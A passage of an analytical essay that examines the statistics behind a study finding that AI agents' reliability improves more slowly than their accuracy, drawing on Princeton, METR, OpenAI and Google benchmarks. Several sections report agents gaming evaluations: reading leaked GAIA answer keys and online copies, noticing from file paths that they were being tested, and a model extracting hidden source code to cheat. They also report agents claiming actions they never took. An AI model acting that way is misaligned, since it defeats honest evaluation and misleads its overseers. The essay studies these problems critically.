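The standard error of a trend line's slope is the typical distance between the scores and the line, divided by the product of the standard deviation of the release dates and the square root of the number of models. For the 15 Princeton agents, whose release dates have a standard deviation of 0.73 years, that product is 0.73 × √15, or about 2.8. On GAIA, accuracy scores typically lie about 12 points from their line, which gives a standard error of a little over 4 points a year. Reliability scores lie about 4.3 points from theirs, which gives 1.5 points a year.

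With so few models, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors in each direction. The table applies this to the rates in the previous section. The last column assumes that the errors in the two rates are independent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, points per year | Reliability, points per year | Reliability's rate as a share of accuracy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 14 to 32 | 0 to 7 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
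| τ-bench | 15 to 33 | 5 to 12 | 0.20 to 0.61 |

The best estimate for GAIA is that reliability improves one-seventh as fast as accuracy, but the data are also consistent with almost no improvement or with one-third of accuracy's rate. On τ-bench, the interval for this ratio includes one-half, the figure Kahn seems to have attributed to the wrong benchmark. The apparent drop from one-half to a little over one-third between the two versions of the study could easily be due to chance.

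Rabanser and colleagues put error bars on each agent's scores. The bars extend one standard error either side, so they should contain the true value about two times in three. When they discuss the trends, the researchers don't give an interval for any slope.

A single model can also affect the measured trend. Without Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest of the 15 models, reliability on GAIA would rise by 2 to 3 points a year instead of 3 to 4. Accuracy, which rises by more than 20 points a year, would rise only 1 or 2 points a year more slowly.

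Correlations from so few models are just as uncertain. To find the interval for a correlation r, statisticians usually convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For the preprint's 14 models, that is 0.30. If r is 0, the 95% interval for z runs from −0.59 to 0.59, which corresponds to correlations from −0.53 to 0.53. Adding a fifteenth model barely narrows this interval.

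This affects one of the study's more discouraging results, that outcome consistency on GAIA has not improved. If outcome consistency had a correlation of 0.5 with release date, it would be rising by about 6.5 points a year. With only fifteen agents, the lack of a visible trend does not rule out a rise of that size.

The formula also treats the agents as independent, but three companies built all of them, and GPT-5.2 appears twice. A company reuses data and training methods from one model to the next, so its successive models will often fall on the same side of the trend line. If the 15 agents provided only as much information as eight independent ones, every standard error would be about 1.4 times as large. If the errors in the two rates are again independent, the difference between the rates would still be about three times its standard error on GAIA and two and a half times on τ-bench.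 But the rise in reliability on GAIA would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

### Chance and the number of tasks

Each score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. If an agent always solves or always fails each task, its accuracy a over T tasks has a standard error of:

√(a(1 − a)/T)

The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 9.8 percentage points for the 26 τ-bench tasks and 3.9 for the 165 GAIA tasks. Running the tasks again would not reduce it for Agent A from the first section, which gets the same results every time. For Agent B, whose results vary from run to run, five runs of the 26 tasks would amount to 130 separate attempts, and the error would shrink to 4.4 points. Real agents are somewhere between these two cases.

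GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% on τ-bench has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, so its average accuracy on all similar airline tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

The choice of tasks affects a trend less than a single score, because every agent attempts the same tasks and an unusually easy selection raises all their scores. The remaining error arises because newer models improve a lot on some tasks and not at all on others. The rate on any one task is at most 60 points a year, a maximum reached if the eight oldest agents always fail it and the seven newest always solve it. If newer models do no worse on any task, the standard deviation of the rate between tasks cannot exceed √(m(M − m)), where M is that maximum and m is the average rate over all tasks. This limit is about 30 points a year on both benchmarks. Dividing it by √T, where T is the number of tasks, gives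 a standard error for the accuracy rate of at most 6 points a year on τ-bench and a little over 2 on GAIA.

Adding this maximum to the uncertainty from the choice of models leaves the gap between the two rates at nearly four standard errors on GAIA but only about two on τ-bench. This calculation is pessimistic, because a task that newer models solve more often usually also raises their predictability, so errors in the two rates partly cancel. Still, the GAIA gap is more certain than the τ-bench gap, because GAIA has six times as many tasks.

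### An uneven mix of models

If something other than age raises or lowers the scores of a group of models, and that group is older or newer than average, the fitted line will count the effect as progress or decline. When the effect is d points, the rate changes by:

d × Σ(x − x̄ for the models in the group) / Σ(x − x̄ for all models)²

Here x is a model's release date and x̄ is the average date. The table gives the result for four groups in the Princeton study.

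| Group | Change in the yearly rate if the group scores 10 points higher |
|---|---|
| Five small models | −2.5 |
| Six reasoning models | +2.3 |
| Four Google models | +1.6 |
| Four models from 2026 | +4.2 |

Small models are concentrated in 2024, so if their size lowers their accuracy, progress looks faster than it is. If they score 20 points lower than large models of the same age, the study overstates the yearly gain in accuracy by about 5 points. The true gap between small and large models may be smaller. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the study classes as small, scored within about three points of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

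Model size also affects reliability, but not always in the same direction. Small models have weaker calibration and robustness, which would make the trend in overall reliability steeper, but they are relatively consistent, which would make the trend in consistency flatter. If size lowers their overall reliability by 5 points, the study overstates the rate of improvement in overall reliability by 1.2 points a year. Correcting both rates on GAIA would give roughly 18 points a year for accuracy and 2.3 for reliability. Both are lower than the uncorrected rates, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

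The companies' models are also unevenly spread over time. The study has no Google model from before March 2025, and Google's four models are on average five months newer than the other 11. A trait shared by Gemini models, such as reporting near-certainty on every task, will therefore look partly like a change over time. If that trait lowered their overall reliability by 5 points, it would reduce the measured improvement in reliability by 0.8 points a year, about a quarter of the rise on GAIA.

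### Different settings

Only the non-reasoning models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling may make the reasoning models look less consistent than they would at that setting. Because the reasoning models are newer on average, this would make the estimated rate of improvement in reliability too low. It should affect accuracy much less, because accuracy is averaged over the runs.

A 10-point loss of consistency in the six reasoning models would reduce the yearly rate of improvement in consistency by 2.3 points. It would reduce the rate for overall reliability by 0.8 points, because consistency makes up a third of that score. That is much too small to explain the gap, but it matters when judging whether consistency is improving at all. The study's data don't show how large the loss is. Researchers could easily test for such a loss in an ordinary model by running the model at both settings.

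Gains from reasoning should count toward how quickly products improve, because users benefit from them. But a comparison meant to show whether each new generation of training improves reliability should use models at similar reasoning settings. The study's 15 agents include models with and without reasoning, so its trend mixes the effects of reasoning and newer training.

Confidence ratings may also not be comparable between older and newer models. If the scaffold can't read a number in the agent's reply, it estimates confidence from how many errors occurred during the run. Older and weaker models may be more likely to reply in the wrong format. If so, more of their ratings come from error counts, and part of the predictability trend reflects this difference in method. Reliability could then appear to improve faster or slower than it really does, depending on whether the error-based estimate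 is more accurate than the model's own.

### One scaffold for every generation

Using the same scaffold for every model can still bias a comparison, because a scaffold can suit some generations better than others. Old models may need detailed instructions and a rigid format, while new ones may do better with more freedom or with software that their developer built specifically for them.

CORE-Bench, a Princeton benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, shows how much the scaffold can matter. In a December 2025 post in Princeton University's *Insights*, Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the reliability study, declared the benchmark solved by Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. His group had published results for the same model only a week earlier, before another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, told them about the updated scaffold.

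If Opus 4.5 and other recent models are similarly held back on GAIA, the estimated rate of improvement in accuracy is too low. The estimate for reliability may also be too low, but finding out by how much would require running the other scaffolds. Rabanser and colleagues plan to add Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also note that running OpenAI's models through its Chat Completions interface, instead of the newer Responses interface, could put the latest ones at a disadvantage.

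The scaffold also imposes a ten-minute time limit. Agents that work longer on hard tasks, as many Claude and Gemini models do on GAIA, are more likely to reach it. They may also finish just within the limit in one run but miss it in the next, depending on how busy the provider's servers are. This would lower both accuracy and outcome consistency, mostly in newer models.

### Answers that leak

The answers to Princeton's 165 GAIA questions have been public since 2023. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, had little chance to learn them in training, but a model from 2026 may have seen them many times. In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such contamination may cause benchmarks to overestimate progress in capability.

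Memorised answers would also raise reliability, though less than they would raise accuracy. A memorised answer is the same on every run, and it doesn't change when a web search fails or the question is reworded. The agent is also right to be confident in it. But outcome consistency stays the same when an agent goes from always failing a task to always passing it, and robustness is already close to its maximum.

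If leaked answers added 10 points to the accuracy of each 2026 model, they would raise the measured yearly gain in accuracy by 4.2 points. If reliability rose with accuracy as it does across the tracker's 15 agents, its yearly gain would increase by about 1 point, so the gap between the two gains would widen by about 3 points. Leaks could not plausibly explain the whole gap on GAIA, which is 20 points a year. Even if they added nothing to reliability, they would have had to add 48 points to the accuracy of the 2026 models, which average 73%. The true average would then be 25%, far below that of earlier agents.

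Agents can also find answers during the test. When Princeton audited its GAIA scaffold for the final version of the study, it found three ways this could happen:

- The agent received only one field from each task's input file, but it could open the folder containing the complete file, which included the correct answer.
- Some questions come with attachments, and the file path to each one contained the name of the benchmark. An agent that noticed this knew it was being tested, and on what.
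- Copies of the answers were available online, for example on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The auditors found many cases in which an agent went straight to a known copy.

The group removed the answers from the input files and the benchmark's name from the paths. Many GAIA questions require web access, so the group left it on and blocked common sites that host the benchmark. An agent might still find a copy elsewhere, and none of these changes affects answers a model learned in training.

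Every agent had access to the leaks, but some could exploit them better than others. Exploring a folder or searching for a benchmark by name takes some skill, and a newer model is more likely to know what GAIA is. The leaks therefore probably made accuracy appear to rise faster in the preprint than it really did. Their effect on consistency is less clear, because an agent that looks up the answer in every run will be perfectly consistent, while one that finds it in three runs out of five will look erratic.

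The audit also found faults that made the tasks too hard. Agents failed every question with an Excel file because of the missing component. They could also import some Python packages but not many of their sub-modules, and could read files but not write them. These faults would have lowered strong agents' scores the most, because weak agents would have failed many of the affected questions anyway. They therefore made accuracy rise too slowly, the opposite of the leaks' effect.

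After the repairs, Opus 4.5's accuracy apparently fell by three points, or about five questions. This is a net change, since removing the leaks lowered the score and fixing the tools raised it. If the working tools offset most of the loss, the leaks could have been worth much more than five questions.

A similar problem had affected Princeton's general leaderboard for agents. According to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*, the group withdrew all results from one scaffold in December 2025. Before each task, that scaffold showed the model worked examples taken from the test itself. The reliability study used a different τ-bench scaffold, so this leak did not affect its scores.

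### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

Princeton lists several kinds of error in the 24 airline tasks that it left out. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details or stored a value in the wrong format. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight it was not allowed to cancel. Some tasks called for flights on dates that had already passed.

The preprint's scores for 13 agents show the effect of removing the faulty tasks. The averages below draw on those scores and on Princeton's scores for the full set, and use the preprint's formula for outcome consistency.

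| Average of 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy on the 24 faulty tasks alone works out to about 25%. Removing those tasks raises predictability because an agent that does a task correctly and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency stays the same on average because wrong answer keys mostly cause consistent failures.

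Faulty tasks lower the scores of strong agents more than those of weak agents, which would have failed many of these tasks even with a correct answer key. This shrinks the measured differences between agents. Across the 13 agents, the standard deviation of accuracy is 11 points on all 50 tasks and 15 points on the verified tasks. For overall reliability, it is 4.4 points on all tasks and 6.4 points on the verified ones.

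If the errors compressed the trends over time in the same way, keeping all 50 tasks would have lowered the measured rate of improvement by roughly a quarter for accuracy and a third for reliability. Both rates would have been misleading, but their ratio would have changed little. Removing the errors shrinks the test from 50 tasks to 26, which raises the standard error from the choice of tasks from 7.1 points to 9.8 at 50% accuracy, where it is largest.

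### Old models on today's servers and today's web

A 2024 model tested in 2026 may not run as it did in 2024, because the provider may have moved it to different hardware or changed the software that runs it. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page suggests that such differences can matter. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many providers, and it compares those providers on airline tasks from a successor to τ-bench. It keeps the policy, the simulated customer, the step limit and the grading the same, and uses the results to decide where to send requests. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it would have little reason to run the test if every provider served a model equally well.

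The direction of this error is uncertain. If providers put less effort into serving old models, those models will look worse than they were, and the estimated rates of improvement in accuracy and reliability will both be too high. But the newest models have the most users, and heavier, more variable server load could make them look less consistent than old ones. The estimated rate for reliability would then be too low.

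Providers also withdraw old models, and nobody outside the company can then test them. If cheap models remain available longer than the flagships of the same period, the old models that can still be tested will be weaker than their generation as a whole. Comparing them with new models would then exaggerate progress in accuracy.

The web has also changed since the GAIA questions were written in 2023. If a page needed to answer a question has disappeared, every agent may fail that question every time. This lowers the accuracy of newer models more, since they would have solved more of those questions, so the measured improvement in accuracy is too small. The consistent failures also raise outcome consistency.

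The error is greater if researchers test old and new models at different times. If the Princeton group ran the four models from 2026 months after some of the old ones, the two sets had access to different versions of the web, and the measured trend would partly reflect that difference. The direction of the error would depend on whether pages had vanished or new copies of the answers had appeared.

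### A design that separates age from the rest

A better study would start by choosing comparable models in every period. It could take one small and one large model from each of three companies in each of five half-years, for a total of 30. Researchers could then fit:

score = company effect + size effect + b × release date + error

The slope b is the yearly rate after removing lasting differences between companies and between small and large models. The 15 Princeton agents are too few for this estimate. A regression with the slope and effects for three companies and three classes of model would have six parameters, leaving nine degrees of freedom to estimate the error.

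Testing 30 models instead of the preprint's 14, over the same range of dates, would reduce the standard errors by about 30%. It would take roughly 1,100 benchmark runs at the preprint's rate, up from about 500. A longer period helps more, since halving the errors takes 60 models over two years but only 15 over four.

Researchers can separate the effect of settings from the effect of age by testing the same model under different settings. They can run every model at its provider's defaults, as most users do, and again at temperature zero where possible. They can run models with adjustable reasoning at a low and a high level, and run every model both in a plain scaffold common to all and in the one its developer recommends. If reliability lags behind accuracy in only one of the scaffolds, the scaffold is part of the explanation.

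To measure drift, the study would include a few open-weight models, which researchers can store and run on their own hardware, so no provider can alter or withdraw them. The team would repeat the same tests on these models in every round, and any change in their scores beyond chance would have to come from the web, the scaffold or the grader. Running old and new models in random order during the same days would keep busy periods and changing web pages from affecting one generation more than another.

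The tasks should be newer than the newest model, with private answers and stored copies of any web pages they need. With 400 tasks, the error from task choice would be at most 2.5 points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks, for example by renaming fields or changing the data. Researchers could then test the same skills every year with answers that no model could have memorised. People would still have to check the answer keys, since half of the original airline tasks were faulty.

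The analysis should fix the scale and metrics in advance and report an interval for the difference between the two rates. It should also check how much the result depends on particular releases. Epoch AI did this for its daily series by leaving out whole blocks covering a tenth of the data. This is more demanding than leaving out single points, because neighbouring releases often share the same advantages.

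Princeton could do a smaller version with the runs it already has. Its 15 agents include five pairs from the same company and class: Claude 3 Haiku and 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Dividing each pair's gains in accuracy and reliability by the time between releases would remove most of the effect of company and size, but five pairs would give only a rough estimate.

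## Whether other measurements show the same gap

The slow rise in reliability could be specific to the agents, benchmarks or formulas that the Princeton group chose. Calculating a yearly rate requires repeating the same measurement on several generations of models, and few other groups have done this. The longest record comes from METR, which measures how long a task models can complete at two different success rates.

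### One curve read at two heights

METR gives the same tasks to models and to people with relevant expertise, and times the people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, and it is shorter because models succeed more often on short tasks.

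METR reads both numbers off one curve. For each model, it fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. If T50 is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve amounts to:

odds of success = (T50 / t)^s

The odds are the ratio of success to failure, so they are 1 at a 50% success rate and 4 at 80%. The exponent s is the steepness of the curve. If s is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. For any other steepness:

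T80 = T50 / 4^(1/s)

If the curve stays equally steep for newer models, the ratio between the horizons stays fixed and both double at the same pace. If the ratio shrinks, the curve has become flatter, and models are reaching longer tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on shorter ones. That would be METR's nearest equivalent to the Princeton finding.

METR found no such lag in its 2025 paper. Since 2019, the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. If the 80% horizon had instead doubled every 232 days, its ratio to the 50% horizon would have almost halved in six years. However, the 50% doubling time had a margin of error of about 40 days either way, so the near-tie is weaker evidence against a lag than it looks.

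### Time horizons since early 2025

The pairs of horizons that METR published later in 2025 are less even. The table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, with two OpenAI models. The figures for the OpenAI models are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Steepness s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 1.0 |
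| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 0.8 |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew 2.3-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.7-fold. The gap seems to have widened further with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its 50% horizon of about five hours was the longest METR had measured, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. But its 80% horizon was only average for the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon had been 25 minutes three months earlier, so an average result was probably well under an hour, which would put the ratio of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon below 0.2.

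These models' results match the direction of the Princeton result, but poor measurement of long tasks could produce the same pattern. Cotra notes that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and more often has to guess how long they would take people. Wrong guesses give easy and hard tasks the same recorded length, which flattens the fitted curve. As models begin to complete the long tasks, their curves could flatten for this reason alone.

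The uncertainty is much larger for the 2026 models. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the model's 80% horizon were exactly one hour, that interval would still allow a ratio anywhere from 0.015 to 0.19. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's tracker gives only a lower limit of 16 hours for the 50% horizon, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates for these two models are too imprecise to show whether the ratio is still falling.

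Cheating makes the newest horizons even harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. If the model cheats more at some task lengths than at others, counting the attempts differently would change the 50% and 80% horizons by different amounts.

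METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse on the work that needs judgement. When they designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff considered none of them useful. This gap is between kinds of task rather than between accuracy and consistency.

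### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why the 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human working time. A long task is then a chain of short steps that must all succeed. Each time the task grows by a fixed amount, the chance of completing it halves:

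success = 2^(−t / T50)

T50 is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. The model has no adjustable steepness, so it predicts the same ratio for every agent:

T80 / T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The idea fits METR's observation, in its 2025 post about the paper, that agents often seem to be limited more by difficulty stringing many actions together than by a lack of skills.

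The prediction that the 80% horizon is roughly one-third of the 50% horizon is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but gets worse for newer models. It gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (measured at 15), 30 for o3 (measured at 20) and 44 for GPT-5 (measured at 25). For Claude Opus 4.5 it gives about 1.6 hours, probably at least twice the true figure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the uncertainty in the 50% horizon alone makes the prediction range from 1.7 to 21 hours.

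Ord has since accepted that the chance of failure is probably not constant. Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, K, to Ord's model:

success = 2^(−(t / T50)^K)

When K is 1, this model is the same as Ord's. When K is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the further it gets into a task. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, which implies a ratio of about 0.15. For people, he found a value of about 0.4, which implies a ratio of 0.06.

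People have a flatter curve than models on METR's tasks, so they do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a model with the same 50% horizon. A low ratio is therefore not unique to AI. If the ratio keeps falling, models will become more like people in this respect.

Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but they diverge widely outside the middle range. The Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic estimate. METR's data are therefore hardly enough to estimate the current horizon for work that requires 99% success, let alone its trend.

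### Research tasks inside OpenAI

*Research acceleration* (2026) compares the March and October success rates of OpenAI's own coding agents on research work, grouped by how long the work would take a person.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

The two groups improved almost equally in percentage points, but the longer tasks improved more in odds. The odds of success on the shorter tasks were twice those on the longer tasks in March, but only 1.6 times those in October. This corresponds to a drop in steepness from 1.0 to about 0.7. Steepness also fell in METR's figures for 2025.

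If the same curves held for shorter tasks, the 50% horizon would have risen from about 50 minutes to more than two hours between March and October, and the 80% horizon only from 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates extrapolate far from two data points. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, October's 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. The 80% horizon would still have grown more slowly than the 50% one, but the difference would be much smaller.

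The mix of tasks may also have changed. As their agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder work of the same nominal length, and they may not do so equally for short and long tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds from OpenAI's figures that the company's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. That suggests benchmark results overstate progress on real work, but it does not show that reliability lags behind accuracy, because the slower growth could affect the 50% horizon just as much.

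### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Even a perfectly measured 80% horizon would not measure repeated-run reliability. Two agents that differ as Agents A and B do could both succeed in 80% of attempts at 25-minute tasks. They would then have the same 80% horizon but outcome consistency scores of 1 and 0.36.

The shape of the curve doesn't separate the two either, because it flattens whether agents still fail certain short tasks every time while mastering many long ones or fail short tasks at random.

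Tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These differences could also explain Hamilton's result. Even if the chance of failure per minute were constant within each task, the agents that got far into their tasks would mostly be working on easier ones, so the average chance of failure per minute would fall with time.

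Comparing horizons at two success levels can support or weaken the broad idea that dependable performance lags, but only repeated runs of the same tasks can test whether agents are becoming more consistent.

### Success in every run, across generations

The clearest record of repeated success over several model generations comes from Princeton's own runs. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, can be calculated from the counts of consistently solved tasks for three of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested on τ-bench, although they do not base their reliability score on it.

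| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 4% to 12% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 46% to 50% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 69% to 73% | 0.83 |

From the oldest model to the newest, single-attempt success rose by 59 percentage points. In the same runs, success in all three attempts (pass^3) rose by between 58 and 69 points, so it at least kept pace, while outcome consistency rose by only 7. The two reliability measures differ because only pass^3 rises when an agent goes from failing consistently to succeeding consistently.

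However, pass^k also has a built-in trend. For an agent with the same chance p on every task, p^k rises slowly at first and steeply later. With four attempts, an improvement in p from 20% to 40% lifts pass^4 by only 2 points, while an improvement from 75% to 95% lifts it by 50. The two measures rise equally fast where:

k × p^(k−1) = 1

All-run success rises more slowly than accuracy until the success rate reaches 58% for three attempts or 63% for four. Above that point it rises faster, because both must reach 100% together. The effect is weaker when tasks differ in difficulty. Still, someone who measured pass^k only on early, weak agents could conclude that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, and someone who measured it only on recent, strong agents could conclude the opposite.

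Scores from different versions of τ-bench cannot be used to extend the table. *A Data-Driven Explanation*, an essay on why agents fail in business, reports that GPT-4o scored about 60% on single attempts at the original benchmark and about 30% when every attempt had to succeed. On the banking tasks of τ³-bench, a repaired successor, GPT-5.2 scored 25.5% on one attempt and 13.4% when all four attempts had to succeed. Both models' scores fell by about half, but these drops do not show whether the gap changed between 2024 and late 2025, because the banking tasks are clearly much harder. GPT-5.2's single-attempt score on them is less than half of GPT-4o's on the original benchmark. Testing GPT-5.2 on the original benchmark could give a very different result.

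The essay also describes a manual review of 131 cases in which an agent passed but broke procedure, for example by misquoting a fee or claiming an action it never took. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of reported successes contained at least one such violation. A high pass^k would not reveal these violations, because the grader checks only the final state.

Another repeated-run result points against the Princeton finding. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) covers agents that look for the root cause of failures. The researchers ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times on every case. Across the methods they tried, the share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol than with Luna. But the share of cases with mixed results was 32% to 36% with Luna and 7% to 8% with Sol. They conclude that "a stronger model mainly buys reliability".

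By the Princeton formula, those shares correspond to a rise in outcome consistency of about 21 to 26 points. If the mixed cases succeeded about half the time, single-run accuracy rose by roughly 14 to 22 points, so consistency improved at least about as much as accuracy. In the one set of runs with a score for each pass, Luna's accuracy was already well above 50% (62%, 69% and 76%), a range where outcome consistency tends to rise with accuracy.

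The comparison can't be used to estimate a yearly rate, because it compares a weak model with a strong one rather than an old model with a new one. The same is true of ShellBench, where GPT-6 Astra repeated its successes much more often than the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Still, both results show that a large gain in capability can bring a large gain in consistency.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark built to measure reliability directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

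The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in total. Under the strict score, family pass^4, a model gets full credit for a family only if it answers consistently across repeated runs and variants. This score therefore combines repeated-run reliability with something like Princeton's prompt robustness. The lenient score, family pass@4, requires only some success within the family. Each question needs a single reply, without tools or a scaffold, so changes to the web or a faulty tool cannot affect the result.

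The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt and had perfect lenient scores. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the difference between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of that difference arises because a model has more chances to fail when it must answer several questions correctly in a row. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly and fails at random would get four in a row right 89% of the time, and 16 in a row 61% of the time. The best models could therefore have strict scores in the eighties even if they were as consistent as their accuracy implies. Even so, these models do not get every version of an easy question right every time, which matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

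Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The τ-bench tasks do not test vision, so the trend in this exam could differ from the trend on τ-bench just because models' visual perception was improving.

Across twelve of the models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lenient score ranges only from 98.5% to 100%, while the strict score ranges from 18.6% to 92.4%. As with Luna and Sol, nearly all the visible difference between weak and strong models is in consistency. But these scores do not give a rate of improvement, because they all date from the same release and the twelve models include small, fast ones as well as flagships.

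Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims that frontier models made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months, but gives no figures. Some of that progress may come from how the researchers chose the questions. In May and June 2026, they tried candidate questions on five models, four times each, and kept a question only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. A question that every model had a 97% chance of answering correctly would still be kept 46% of the time. The models would tend to fail such questions less often on a later test, so they would seem to have improved even if they hadn't.

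The filter also favours questions that those five models in particular (including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) get wrong. A newer model with different weaknesses would score higher than they do, even if it made just as many mistakes on easy questions in general.

Google plans to keep the exam current through a competition, running until 15 December, in which people submit everyday questions that today's models get wrong. Adding such questions will lower the scores of whichever models are current at the time. To measure a trend, Google would have to keep the original 544 questions separate and test older and newer models on them under the same conditions.

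## What a slower reliability trend would imply

Reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in their plain-language account. If the linear trend in the preprint's scores continued, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, and they think unreliability will hold back deployment unless developers work on it directly.

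### From 90% to 99.9%

The group rejects the straight line partly because it expects each tenfold cut in unreliability (1 minus reliability) to be as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take as much work as going from 90% to 99%, although it adds only 0.9 percentage points instead of 9.

Suppose an agent's reliability rose from 80% to 90% over the past two years. On a linear trend, that is 5 percentage points a year. Unreliability also halved, from 20% to 10%. If it keeps halving every two years, a tenfold cut takes about 6.6 years (2 / log₁₀ 2).

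| Assumption | 90% to 99% | 99% to 99.9% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points every year | 1.8 years | 0.2 years | 2 years |
| Equal time for each tenfold cut | 6.6 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

Both forecasts fit the same past scores, and real scores allow forecasts that differ just as much. On Princeton's τ-bench results, the four models from 2026 average 0.87 for overall reliability. If that average rises by 8 or 9 points a year, it will reach 1 in about a year and a half. If each tenfold cut in the gap between the average and 1 takes equally long, it will need about five years to reach 0.987. On GAIA, where the average is 0.82, a straight-line rise would reach 1 in about five years, while tenfold cuts at a steady pace would bring the average to 0.982 in roughly ten.

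Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, independently described the same pattern to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it a "march of nines", in which each extra nine takes the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.9% would take three to five years.

Patel objected that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Moving an agent into a new field might then be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that work language models eliminate, since they still make many mistakes.

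Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, a company that doubles its effort could reach the next one in half the time, so the 13 years in the example depend on effort staying constant.

Today's benchmarks are too small to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs the agent to complete about 3,000 different tasks without a failure, because 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. The two Princeton benchmarks together have fewer than 200 tasks.

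### How reliable unattended work must be

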